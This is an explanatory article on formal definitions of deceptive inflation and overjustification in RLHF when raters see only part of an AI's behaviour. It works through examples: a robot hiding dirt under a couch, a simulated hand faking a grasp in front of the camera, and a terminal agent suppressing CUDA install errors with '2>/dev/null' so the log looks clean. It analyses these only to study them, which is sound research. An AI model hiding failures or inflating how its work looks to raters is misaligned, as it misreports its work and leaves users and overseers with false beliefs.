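# Formal definitions of deceptive inflation and overjustification in reinforcement learning from human feedback

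## Learning a reward from a human rater

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. A human rater compares two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. An algorithm uses many such choices to work out a numerical score that would explain them, and the AI is then trained to score as high as it can. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all used RLHF or a variant of it on their language models.

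Raters often see only part of what an AI did. When an assistant installs software, for instance, its user never looks at many of the steps. The AI may then learn to make its work look better than it is, or it may do the work properly but waste effort on proving it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) named the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Both can be defined mathematically, given a true measure of how good the behaviour was, a model of what the rater believes after seeing part of it, and a reference policy, meaning another way of behaving to compare it with. Showing that RLHF produces either failure takes more, including assumptions about how raters choose and how well the training works.

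### States, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process, a series of situations and choices. Suppose a robot has one evening to clean a two-room flat. A state is a full description of the flat at one moment, including where the robot stands, which rooms are clean, and what lies under the couch. An action is something the robot can do next, such as mopping the kitchen. Each action leads to a new state, which sometimes depends partly on chance, since the mop might break. The robot chooses its actions using a policy, written π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. One evening produces a trajectory, the sequence of states s₀, s₁, … up to the last.

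A reward function R attaches a number to every state, according to what the flat's owner cares about. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory s gives its return:

G(s) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later moments count for less; at γ = 1 all moments count equally. Suppose γ = 1 and the owner awards one point per clean room at each moment. An evening that starts with two dirty rooms, then has one clean room, then two, earns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If the mop breaks before the living room is clean, the evening earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. If the mop breaks one evening in four, the policy "kitchen first, then living room" earns ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 2 = 2.75 on average. This average is the policy's true value, J(π), and the best policy is the one with the highest J.

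All this assumes that somebody can write R down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out how hard it is to express even a clean table or a scrambled egg as a function of a robot's sensor readings. If the formula is only rough, the robot often learns behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person who wrote it wanted. RLHF makes use of the fact that people can recognise a good result much more easily than they can specify one.

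### Comparison, fitting and training

The 2017 method ran three processes at once. A policy acted in a simulated environment and produced trajectories. Human contractors watched pairs of short video clips from those trajectories and said which clip they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. A neural network learned a reward function that predicted their answers, while the policy trained to maximize the predicted reward. Clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. The experiments with real people needed between thirty minutes and five hours of their time, and the raters judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

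Language models are trained with a longer version of this process, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) divide into three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers written by people. They then collect comparisons between answers and fit a reward model to them. In one example from the survey, a rater compared two answers to a question about who the South African president is, and preferred the one that named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources over the one that said only "Jacob Zuma". Finally, developers train the model to score highly under the reward model, usually with a penalty for straying far from its starting point, because a policy that strays can exploit the reward model's mistakes. In this setup, the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action. Lang and colleagues keep the older formulation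 with a sequence of states, which suits assistants that run one command after another, and they omit the penalty.

Either version needs an assumption about how a rater's choices relate to the returns. The usual one is Boltzmann-rational choice, also known as the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a rater prefers trajectory s to trajectory s′ is

P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

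The function σ turns any number into a probability. If two returns are equal, the rater picks each option with probability 50%, and the probability of picking the better one climbs towards 100% as the gap widens. The positive number β sets how sharply it climbs. A rater with a high β seldom picks the worse option, while one with β close to zero chooses almost at random. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Real raters depart from the model in several ways, but it is a generous assumption about them, and deceptive inflation and overjustification can occur even when the rater is careful.

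### What a rater who sees everything reveals

The function σ is useful because it is invertible. If a rater prefers one trajectory to another with probability p, the difference in their returns, multiplied by β, is ln(p / (1 − p)).

In the flat example, suppose β = 1 and the owner watches everything. The robot cleans both rooms on evening A, the mop breaks on evening B, and the robot never leaves its charger on evening C. The returns are 3, 2 and 0, respectively. A researcher who does not know these returns repeatedly asks the owner to compare A with B and A with C. The owner prefers A to B 73.1% of the time, and ln(0.731 / 0.269) is 1.0, so A is worth one point more than B. The owner prefers A to C 95.3% of the time, so A is worth three points more than C. The researcher can then infer, without asking the owner to compare B with C, that B is worth two points more and that the owner would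 prefer it in about 88.1% of comparisons.

The researcher cannot determine the zero point of the returns from the rater's choices. Returns of 103, 102 and 100 would produce the same choices as 3, 2 and 0. This does not affect which policy is best, because adding 100 to every trajectory's return adds 100 to every policy's average and preserves their order. If β were unknown, the unit of measurement would also be undetermined, but this would not affect the choice of policy either. In the 2017 experiments, the researchers rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero because the comparisons did not determine the zero point.

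Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved the general result that, with unlimited comparisons from a Boltzmann-rational rater who sees whole trajectories, the choice probabilities determine G up to an additive constant, and therefore which policies are best. They do not determine R, the moment-by-moment reward. For example, giving the robot half a point for picking up the mop and taking it back when the robot puts the mop down changes no total, as long as every evening ends with the mop on its hook. Such changes, called potential shaping, make the reward function ambiguous but do not affect what the robot should do.

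The result depends on the rater making mistakes. An owner who never erred would always prefer A to B and B to C, so the researcher would learn the order of the three evenings but not how far apart their returns are. Those differences matter when outcomes are random. Suppose one policy always delivers evening B and another delivers A or C on the toss of a coin. If the returns of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, the safe policy has the higher expected return, 2 against 1.5. If they are 3, 1 and 0, the order is the same but the gamble is better, 1.5 against 1. Boltzmann errors reveal these differences because they become rarer as the gap between two returns grows, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other patterns of error would not.

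So RLHF has a sound justification in an ideal case with unlimited data, a correct model of the rater's errors, and a rater who sees the whole trajectory. Lang and colleagues keep the unlimited data and the Boltzmann model of the rater's choices, but assume the rater sees less of the trajectory.

### The robot hand, the diamond and the broom

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the method, describes a case in which the raters' restricted view spoiled the training. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to hold it. The raters could not distinguish this from a real grasp on their screens, so their comparisons rewarded both. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

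Improving the view may not always be possible. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault in which an AI guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. The AI searches for sequences of actions that people would approve of based on what the camera will show. They would approve of a plan that keeps the diamond safe, but also of one that lets a thief take the diamond and hold a picture of it in front of the lens. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered adding more cameras but were not content to rely on that. A capable enough system might get round them all, and they thought it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. The vault is a thought experiment and the robot hand is an observation, but in both cases two states of the world differ in value and look identical.

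In both cases, the work looks better than it is. The best illustration of the opposite failure comes from Scott Emmons, who co-wrote *When Your AIs Deceive You* and described his childhood chores to Filan in episode 33 of the AI safety podcast AXRP. His parents wanted a clean house and he wanted to go out and play. One strategy was to sweep the dirt under the couch, which made his parents think the house was cleaner than it was. Another was to carry the broom through the living room on the way to wherever he was cleaning, even when that was not the shortest route, so that his parents would see him at work. The detour slowed the cleaning and disturbed his parents while they watched television, but it correctly showed them that he was cleaning.

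The broom is a case of overjustification, a term borrowed from psychology but used here with a different meaning. People who receive an outside reward for something they already enjoy can come to enjoy it less for its own sake, which psychologists call the "overjustification effect". In an early experiment, from 1971, Edward Deci had students work on puzzles over three sessions and paid some of them in the second session only. When the payments stopped, those students spent less of their free time on the puzzles than students who had never been paid. Lang and colleagues describe their term as a nod to this effect, but their definition doesn't refer to enjoyment or inner motivation, and it can apply to an AI that has neither. Emmons instead explains the word by its parts, with "justification" meaning correcting a rater who undervalues the work and "over" meaning doing so at the expense of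 the task.

Overjustification more closely resembles costly signalling in economics, in which people give something up to demonstrate a quality they really have. Filan raised the comparison, and Emmons agreed that the ideas looked similar, except that the sender of a costly signal is the one who gives something up, whereas in overjustification the human is worse off and the AI gets the higher score.

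### What a definition has to supply

Formalizing these stories requires a true value and an apparent value. The true value covers everything the rater cares about, seen or unseen. G and J already do this, since the state of the flat includes the dirt under the couch. The apparent value is the return a rater would expect after seeing only the visible part, so it depends on the rater's beliefs as well as the camera image. Trusting parents who see a bare floor will conclude that the room is clean, while parents who remember last week will wonder about the couch. A definition therefore has to include a model of what the particular rater believes.

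A gap between apparent and true value does not by itself mean the AI has failed, because people are often wrong whatever the AI does. Emmons and colleagues give the example of a phone book. Nobody knows which name is on page 79, and a robot could fix that by reading the book aloud, which raises the question of whether a robot that stands still is deceiving people. Counting only errors about the return excludes this case, since nobody's values depend on that name. Errors about the return still need a baseline, a policy used to measure how wrong the rater would have been anyway. Lang and colleagues use a policy that is optimal under the rater's true values, so they compare the AI with one that does the task well rather than one that teaches the rater perfectly.

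Sweeping dirt under the couch and carrying the broom past the parents both raise the apparent value of the house, so the definitions distinguish them by the error each one changes. Hiding the dirt makes the parents overestimate the house by more than before, and Lang and colleagues class any increase in error as misleading. Carrying the broom past them reduces an underestimate, which counts as informing, and informing people is normally good. A test for accuracy would therefore flag only the hidden dirt, so the definition of overjustification also requires that the true value fell.

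## The definitions and the theorem that connects them

*When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), the first version of *When Your AIs Deceive You*, builds the apparent value from descriptions of what the rater sees and what the rater concludes from it. The published version renames one failure and changes one inequality sign in that failure's definition. The change of sign matters for the theorem.

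### What the rater sees and believes

Suppose the owner of the two-room flat watches the evening on cameras that show both rooms but not the space under the couch. An observation kernel describes the cameras by giving the probability P_O(oₜ | sₜ) that the owner sees the picture oₜ when the state is sₜ. The kernel is deterministic if each state always produces the same picture, and random if the same state can produce different pictures, as when a camera sometimes fogs up. A deterministic kernel can still lose information, because dirt in the bin and dirt under the couch both produce a picture of a bare floor. Over a whole trajectory s, the owner sees a sequence of pictures, O(s).

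The robot sees the full state, which includes where the cameras in the flat point. It cannot change the observation kernel, but it can change the state, so turning a camera to the wall is an ordinary action in this framework. Lang and colleagues leave out the case of an AI that reports on its own work, such as one that manages somebody's savings and falsely tells them that the savings are growing.

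The owner's belief B(s | o) is the probability they give to trajectory s after seeing the picture sequence o. Lang and colleagues require only that these probabilities add up to 1 for each o. A careful owner might arrive at B by Bayes' rule, starting from knowledge of the flat and a guess about how robots behave, but B can also describe the beliefs of a gullible or paranoid owner. The owner doesn't know which policy the robot is following, so B stays the same while training changes the policy.

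The owner can now put a value on a picture sequence by averaging the true returns of the trajectories that might lie behind it:

(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s), summed over all trajectories s.

The notation comes from matrix multiplication. B is a table with one row for each picture sequence and one column for each trajectory, and multiplying it by the list of returns gives the average for every row.

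Suppose the owner sees the living-room floor become bare, and thinks it 80% likely that the dirt is gone and 20% likely that it is under the couch. A properly cleaned flat earns 3 points over the evening and one with hidden dirt earns 2, so the owner expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8. Lang and colleagues call this the observation return of the trajectory, written G_obs:

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)).

| What happens | True return G | What the cameras show | Observation return G_obs |
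|---|---|---|---|
| The robot cleans both rooms | 3 | Bare floors | 2.8 |
| The robot cleans the kitchen and sweeps the living-room dirt under the couch | 2 | Bare floors | 2.8 |
| The mop breaks before the living room is clean | 2 | A dirty living room | 2 |

If the kernel is random, G_obs(s) also averages over the observations that s might produce. The observation value of a policy, J_obs(π), is the average of G_obs over the policy's trajectories, just as J(π) is the average of G.

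Rearranging the sums shows that J weights each trajectory's return by how often the trajectory happens, while J_obs weights it by the average probability the rater assigns to that trajectory having happened. A policy can therefore raise J_obs by making the rater believe more often that an evening was good, whether or not good evenings become more common.

### What naive RLHF maximises

The owner compares two evenings by how good they look. Lang and colleagues keep the Boltzmann-rational model of choice and replace true returns with expected ones:

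P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β(G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′))).

When the rater sees everything and believes what they see, G_obs equals G and the formula reduces to the usual one.

Naive RLHF treats the same choices as if the owner had seen everything. It looks for a return function Ĝ that satisfies

P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β(Ĝ(s) − Ĝ(s′))).

Since σ is invertible, the two formulas give the same probabilities only if the differences inside them are equal:

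Ĝ(s) − Ĝ(s′) = G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′).

Fixing s′ and letting s vary over all the other trajectories gives Ĝ(s) = G_obs(s) + c, where c is the same for every s. With unlimited comparisons, naive RLHF therefore learns the observation return up to an additive constant. In the flat, with β = 1, the owner prefers the evening with the hidden dirt to the evening with the broken mop 69% of the time. The learning system therefore assigns the hidden-dirt evening a return 0.8 points higher, although both evenings have a true return of 2. The owner chooses proper cleaning and hidden dirt equally often when comparing them, so the system assigns them equal returns.

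The constant does not affect which policies are best, so training on Ĝ favours exactly those with the highest J_obs. Proposition 4.1 states this result for naive RLHF with deterministic observations and unlimited comparisons. Scott Emmons described the simplest case to Filan, in which neither the environment nor the observations involve chance. RLHF then ranks all trajectories by the rater's estimate and picks the top one, so a trajectory with excellent results that the rater cannot see ranks below a worse one whose results are visible.

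Random observations break the argument at the step that inverts σ. Suppose β = 1, the lens is foggy half the time, and one evening looks 4 points better than another through a clear lens but no better through a foggy one. The owner prefers the first evening 98.2% of the time with a clear lens and 50% with a foggy one, or 74.1% overall. Inverting σ at 74.1% gives a difference of 1.05 points, but the average difference is 2. The learned returns are no longer G_obs plus a constant, so the policy that maximises them may not maximise J_obs.

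The derivation also requires a learning system flexible enough to represent G_obs. A true return is a sum of rewards for single moments, but a rater's estimate may not be, since a picture late in the evening can change what the rater thinks about an earlier one. Many reward models score each moment and add up the scores, so they may be unable to match G_obs exactly. Lang and colleagues assume that the learning system is not restricted in this way. Emmons suggested to Filan that the restriction might sometimes help, because a system that traced the rater's rankings back to individual states could identify which part of a trajectory the rater valued and leave out the wasteful display that came with it.

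The argument also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that trains the policy on the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Lang and colleagues rely on a theorem by Hejna and Sadigh about inverse preference learning, a more general method that includes DPO. According to the theorem, the trained policy maximises an implicit reward function that matches the rater's choices as well as possible. If the rater made those choices from partial observations, the implicit returns are again G_obs. Developers therefore cannot avoid the problem by dropping the reward model, because the rater's mistaken estimates are already in the comparisons. Lang and colleagues omit the penalty for straying from the starting model, but DPO usually includes it. A policy trained with the penalty balances it against J_obs and may not reach the highest J_obs.

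### Two errors and four behaviours

G_obs can miss G in either direction, and Lang and colleagues measure the two directions separately. The overestimation error and the underestimation error of a trajectory are

E+(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)),

E−(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

When the robot hides the dirt, the owner expects 2.8 points and gets 2, so E+ is 0.8 and E− is 0. When the robot cleans properly, the owner still expects only 2.8 because they suspect it may have hidden dirt, but they get 3, so E+ is 0 and E− is 0.2.

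E+(π) and E−(π) are averages over the trajectories of a policy π, so both can be positive at once. Suppose the robot hides the dirt one evening in five and cleans properly on the other four. The owner's 80% belief is then right on average, and J and J_obs are both 2.8. But the owner misjudges every evening, and E+ and E− are both 0.16. These errors cancel when J is subtracted from J_obs.

An AI can raise or lower each of the two errors relative to a reference policy, which gives four behaviours. The table shows how each behaviour changes the rater's estimate when the true return stays the same.

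| | The rater's estimate rises | The rater's estimate falls |
|---|---|---|
| The AI misleads the rater | E+ rises: the robot hides dirt under the couch | E− rises: the robot cleans the living room but leaves a dirty rug on top |
| The AI informs the rater | E− falls: the robot lifts the couch to show that the floor is clean | E+ falls: the robot lifts the couch to show the dirt it missed |

An AI trained to maximise J_obs has a reason to do the things in the left-hand column but not those in the right-hand one. Emmons told Filan that he found it helpful to keep all four cells in mind, even though the theorem concerns only two. He saw some hope in the lower left-hand cell, because the training that rewards an AI for tricking people also rewards it for informing them about what it does well.

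### The two definitions

In the published version, a policy π shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy π_ref if

E+(π) > E+(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref).

It shows overjustification relative to π_ref if

E−(π) < E−(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref).

The conditions for deceptive inflation follow a plain-English definition of deception by Park and colleagues, which Emmons summarised for Filan as "inducing a false belief in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth". The condition on E+ represents the false belief. The comparison with a reference policy represents inducing it, since the rater's belief must be more wrong than it would have been under that policy. The condition on J_obs represents the outcome pursued, which for an AI trained with RLHF is the rater's good opinion.

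The second condition excludes clumsiness. Suppose a robot knocks over a plant, and the owner sees some of the soil on the floor but not the rest behind the shelf. The owner overestimates the state of the flat by more than before, so E+ rises. But the owner also rates the evening lower than if the plant were still standing, so J_obs falls and there is no deceptive inflation.

The formal definition is narrower than Park and colleagues' because it counts only false beliefs that overestimate the return. An AI that made its good work look bad would also induce a false belief, but it would raise E− instead of E+. The formal definition is also broader in one respect, because "pursuit" normally implies a purpose and the second condition requires only that the apparent value go up. Emmons told Filan that this was deliberate. If an AI learns by trial and error to do things that worsen people's beliefs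 and improve its ratings, he was willing to call that deception regardless of what the AI knew or intended.

Lang and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the first version that they had formally defined "deception", but in the published abstract they changed the term to "deceptive inflation", which reflects the narrower content. The definition in the first version already used the name "deceptive inflating", but it required only that J_obs(π) be at least as high as J_obs(π_ref).

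The behaviours Lang and colleagues had in mind include stealing money unseen and later depositing it in full view, manipulating experimental data to get a positive result, and altering what a program writes to its log. In the first two, the AI does something bad in a blind spot so that it can do something impressive in the open. In the third, it creates the blind spot itself.

The paper's example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could report on the past week in 15 minutes and leave 45 for planning the next steps. If the student instead spends the whole hour on the report, the adviser learns more about how good the work was, so E− may well fall. But this leaves no time to plan, and the adviser would have preferred the shorter report, so J falls too. If the longer report had taken no time from planning, J would have stayed the same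 and the student would only have been informative.

### The theorem and its proof

The definitions alone leave open whether naive RLHF could fail in some third way, but Theorem 4.5 rules this out when observations are deterministic. Let π_true be a policy that maximises J but not J_obs, and let π_obs be a policy that maximises J_obs but not J. Then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to π_true.

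The proof starts from an identity. For any trajectory s,

E+(s) − E−(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s).

To see this, consider the three possible cases. If the rater overestimates s, then E− is zero and E+ is the difference on the right. If the rater underestimates s, then E+ is zero and E− is the same difference with its sign reversed, so subtracting it restores the sign. If the rater is exactly right, both sides are zero. Averaging over the trajectories of a policy π gives

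E+(π) − E−(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Most of the remaining work goes into Lemma D.2, which applies to any two policies π and π_ref. If J(π) < J(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref), so that π is worse but looks better, then π shows at least one of the two failures relative to π_ref. Under these conditions, both the gain in apparent value and the loss in true value are positive, and so is their sum:

[J_obs(π) − J_obs(π_ref)] + [J(π_ref) − J(π)] > 0.

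Grouping the terms by policy gives

[J_obs(π) − J(π)] − [J_obs(π_ref) − J(π_ref)] > 0.

By the identity, each bracket equals the E+ of that policy minus its E−. Substituting these and grouping the terms by type of error gives

[E+(π) − E+(π_ref)] + [E−(π_ref) − E−(π)] > 0.

The lemma follows because at least one of two numbers with a positive sum must be positive. If the first bracket is positive, E+ has risen, and since J_obs is higher by assumption, π shows deceptive inflation. If the second bracket is positive, E− has fallen, and since J is lower by assumption, π shows overjustification.

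The theorem follows from applying the lemma with π = π_obs and π_ref = π_true. By Proposition 4.1, π_obs is the target of naive RLHF. Since π_obs maximises J_obs and π_true does not, J_obs(π_obs) > J_obs(π_true). Since π_true maximises J and π_obs does not, J(π_obs) < J(π_true). (The printed proof reverses this last inequality, evidently by mistake.) Both conditions of the lemma therefore hold.

The algebra also shows that the rise in E+ plus the fall in E− exactly equals the gain in apparent value plus the loss in true value. If a trained policy looks 2 points better than the reference but is really 4 points worse, the two changes add up to 6, and at least one of them is 3 or more. How the 6 points divide between them depends on the task and on what the rater believes, and the proof doesn't determine it. The result also applies only to averages. As Lang and colleagues note, the trained policy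 may make a particular trajectory more or less common regardless of how the rater misjudges it, as long as the averages satisfy the theorem.

The lemma is in some ways more useful than the theorem because it doesn't assume that training reaches the policy that looks best to the rater. Emmons told Filan that the paper makes this assumption and does not examine how training would get there. The lemma applies to any policy that looks better than the reference but is worse, including one that is only partly trained or was trained with a penalty. The reference doesn't have to be optimal either, although the theorem uses an optimal one to guarantee that π_obs is worse.

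### What the rater's belief contributes

The lemma holds for any proxy, meaning a score that stands in for the true value, when the proxy goes up and the true value goes down. Its proof uses only the true return, a second function on trajectories, and their averages, so any other function could replace G_obs. Suppose a developer scores a writing assistant by the length of its answers, at one point per hundred words. If the trained assistant writes longer and worse answers than a reference assistant, the word count either overestimates its quality by more than it does for the reference assistant or underestimates it by less. This can happen without anyone holding a false belief or the assistant justifying itself to anyone. The words "deceptive" and "justification" fit only because G_obs is what a rater believes about the return.

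The belief also fixes the zero point, which neither the rater's comparisons nor a reward model fitted to them can determine. Naive RLHF learns G_obs + c, where c could be any number. Suppose a researcher calculated E+ and E− from this learned score. If c were large and positive, the score would exceed the true return on every trajectory, E− would be zero for every policy, and any policy that looked better and was worse would show deceptive inflation. If c were large and negative, E+ would be zero for every policy, and the same policy would show overjustification instead, though its behaviour had not changed. To tell the failures apart, the researcher has to know what return the rater expects, on the same scale as the true return.

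### When two policies look equally good

The lemma requires π to have a strictly higher J_obs than the reference policy. But a policy that maximises J_obs can tie with π_true if π_true also maximises J_obs. In the main text, Lang and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding policies that are optimal under both objectives. Their restatement in the appendix, Theorem D.3, omits this exclusion and requires only that π_obs does not maximise J. Their proof then shows that J_obs(π_obs) ≥ J_obs(π_true) and applies the lemma, which requires a strict inequality.

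The restated theorem is false under the published definitions, and the flat is a counterexample. Suppose the robot can either clean properly or sweep the living-room dirt under the couch, and the owner trusts it completely, so a bare floor convinces them the dirt is gone. Both policies then have a J_obs of 3, but cleaning has a J of 3 and hiding has a J of 2, so hiding maximises J_obs but not J. Relative to cleaning, hiding raises E+ from 0 to 1 but does not raise J_obs, so it is not deceptive inflation. It is not overjustification either, because E− is 0 under both policies.

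If the owner is only 80% sure that a bare floor means a clean room, both policies have a J_obs of 2.8. Hiding the dirt raises E+ from 0 to 0.8, but again this doesn't count as deceptive inflation because J_obs is unchanged. E− falls from 0.2 to 0, because there is no longer any good work for the owner to undervalue, and J falls from 3 to 2. Hiding the dirt therefore counts only as overjustification, even though the robot does nothing to prove its work to the owner. More generally, a worse policy with the same J_obs as the reference policy counts as overjustification if E− falls, and otherwise meets neither definition.

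The first version's definition would have identified deceptive inflation in both cases, since it required only that J_obs not decrease. It would also have made the restated theorem true. The appendix proof of the lemma still begins by assuming J_obs(π) ≥ J_obs(π_ref), so the restatement is probably left over from that version.

Any two trajectories that produce the same observations have the same G_obs, so ties between trajectories are common wherever the rater has a blind spot. Ties between policies break more easily, because a policy's value also includes the times it fails. Suppose the mop breaks one evening in four before the robot can clean the living room, but sweeping the dirt under the couch always works. The fully trusting owner then gives cleaning 2.75 points on average and hiding 3, so hiding the dirt is deceptive inflation under either version of the definition. The same is likely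 true of OpenAI's simulated robot hand, since holding a ball is harder than appearing to hold it.

When a tie is exact, naive RLHF gives the robot no reason to prefer hiding the dirt to cleaning it up, and chance may decide which it learns. This partly justifies the strict inequality, because a robot that gains no approval by hiding the dirt is hardly hiding it to gain approval. But the dirt is still under the couch, and the owner still falsely believes it isn't.

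## First example: an agent hides a failed installation

Lang and colleagues show how a log that shows no errors can mislead a rater. In their example, a software assistant runs commands in a user's terminal, and the rater sees only a log of the messages that the commands print, not the computer itself. The example has seven states, eight possible trajectories and six policies worth considering, so a reader can work through all of it by hand.

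### The task and the log

The user wants drivers and CUDA installed on a computer with an Nvidia graphics card. The drivers let the operating system use the card, and CUDA lets other programs run calculations on it. Installing the drivers always works. Installing CUDA works with probability p if the drivers are in place and always fails without them.

Once the drivers are in place, the assistant can stop, install CUDA with normal logging, or install CUDA with `2>/dev/null` added to the command. On Unix-like systems, this suffix discards a program's error messages but keeps its ordinary output. The log therefore shows the usual success message if the installation succeeds and nothing if it fails. The suffix doesn't change the chance of success.

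Working drivers are worth 1 point to the user and a working CUDA is worth 10. A failed installation subtracts 5 points because it may break something else on the computer, as Scott Emmons explained to Filan. If the assistant hides the failure, the penalty is 5 + r points, where r ≥ 0 measures how much the user minds the concealment. The table gives the returns for r = 1.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True return G | Log entry about CUDA |
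|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | None |
| installs CUDA successfully, with or without the suffix | 11 | Success message |
| fails to install CUDA, with normal logging | −4 | Error message |
| fails to install CUDA and hides the error | −5 | None |

The rater can't tell whether the agent stopped after installing the drivers or tried to install CUDA and hid the failure. Both leave a log with a success message for the drivers and nothing about CUDA. Missing error messages can also mislead software. In one run described in *Failure as a Process* (2026), a coding agent took a failed command's empty output as a sign of success and started building a website in the wrong directory.

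Lang and colleagues write p_H for the rater's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see this log. They give the remaining probability, 1 − p_H, to the assistant having stopped. The return they expect is therefore

G_obs = (1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H(5 + r).

With r = 1 and p_H = 0.5, a silent log looks worth −2 points, which is too low if the assistant stopped and too high if it hid a failure.

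Two other pairs of trajectories also produce identical logs. A successful installation looks the same with and without the suffix, but this is harmless because both are worth 11. An empty log could mean that the assistant did nothing, or that it tried to install CUDA without the drivers and hid the error. Lang and colleagues assume that the rater is equally suspicious of this log, which simplifies the algebra.

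### Why hiding wins

Suppose p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_H = 0.5. With normal logging, the assistant earns 11 half the time and −4 the other half, which averages 3.5. The rater can tell from the log which of the two happened, so J_obs is also 3.5 and both errors are zero.

If the assistant hides its failures, it earns 11 half the time and −5 the other half, so J is 3. But each failure looks worth −2 to the rater, so J_obs is higher, at 4.5. The rater overestimates each failure by 3 points, and failures happen half the time, so E+ is 1.5.

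| Policy after installing the drivers | J | J_obs | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The three policies that skip the drivers do worse than these on both J and J_obs. Normal logging has the highest J, so it is the reference policy. Hiding errors has the highest J_obs, so naive RLHF selects it. Relative to normal logging, it raises E+ from 0 to 1.5 and J_obs from 3.5 to 4.5, so it is deceptive inflation. It isn't overjustification, because E− is zero under both policies. The 1-point gain in apparent value and the half-point loss in true value add up to the 1.5-point rise in E+, as the proof of the theorem requires.

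The same preference appears in single comparisons. With β = 1, a rater who compares a log containing an error message with a silent log prefers the silent one 88% of the time. A rater who knew that the silent log hid a failure would prefer the reported failure 73% of the time. Emmons told Filan that an assistant might try the suffix at random during training, get better ratings because people no longer see error messages, and so use the suffix more.

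The loss of true value in this example is small because the penalty for concealment, r, is small. The loss is (1 − p)r, the chance of failure multiplied by the penalty. If r = 0, the user doesn't mind concealment and the two policies are equally good. Hiding errors still meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because E+ and J_obs both rise and the definition doesn't require J to fall. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the policy that looks best is also one of the truly best policies.

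### How much suspicion it takes

Hiding errors and logging them differ only when the installation fails, which happens with probability 1 − p. A reported failure then looks worth −4 and a silent log looks worth 1 − p_H(5 + r). Subtracting the first from the second and multiplying by the chance of failure gives

J_obs(hide) − J_obs(log) = (1 − p)[5 − p_H(5 + r)].

This is positive, and hiding looks better, when

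p_H < 5 / (5 + r).

For r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83. It is the loss from a reported failure divided by the loss from a hidden one, both measured against stopping. The more the user minds concealment, the less suspicious they need to be, so the threshold falls to 0.5 at r = 5 and 0.1 at r = 45. The chance of success affects how much the assistant gains by hiding errors, but not whether it gains.

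Hiding a failure helps the agent only if the rater is not too suspicious of a silent log. Suppose the rater's suspicion rises to 0.9, with p still at 0.5 and r at 1. The rater then values a silent log at −4.4 points, slightly less than the −4 of a reported failure. Hiding errors has a J_obs of 3.3, while normal logging still has 3.5, so naive RLHF selects normal logging, which is in fact the best policy.

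With r = 1, the assistant's behaviour changes only when the rater believes that more than five in six of these silent logs conceal a failure, so the improvement comes in a single jump. If suspicion rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the rater makes smaller mistakes and E+ under the hiding policy falls from 1.5 to 0.6, but the assistant still hides its errors and J stays at 3.

### When the best policy is to stop

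Attempting the installation adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails, so it is worthwhile when 10p − 5(1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/3. At p = 0.5, the assistant should therefore attempt it. Now suppose that p = 0.1 and keep r = 1. The assistant should install the drivers and stop.

| Policy after installing the drivers | J | J_obs at p_H = 0.5 | J_obs at p_H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
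| Install CUDA with normal logging | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any error | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.86 |

At p_H = 0.9, naive RLHF selects normal logging, so the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail and lets the user see any error. This policy shows overjustification because, relative to stopping, it lowers E− from 5.4 to 0 but also lowers J from 1 to −2.5. It does not show deceptive inflation, because E+ is zero under both policies.

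Lang and colleagues explain that the assistant makes the attempt only to prove that it isn't making one secretly. This identifies the cause correctly but slightly oversimplifies the gain. Normal logging looks 1.9 points better than stopping. Reported failures contribute 0.36 of this, because they are common and look a little better than silence. The other 1.54 points come from the one attempt in ten that succeeds, which looks far better than silence. Both contributions depend on the suspicion of a secret attempt, which lowers the apparent value of stopping by 5.4 points. Without that suspicion, the attempt would correctly appear worse than stopping.

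At p_H = 0.5, the assistant hides its errors instead. Lang and colleagues class this as deceptive inflation because, compared with stopping, E+ rises from 0 to 2.7 and J_obs from −2 to −0.7. They don't mention that it also meets their definition of overjustification, since E− falls from 3 to 0 and J from 1 to −3.4. As with the dirt under the couch, E− falls only because the assistant has given up the behaviour that the rater undervalued.

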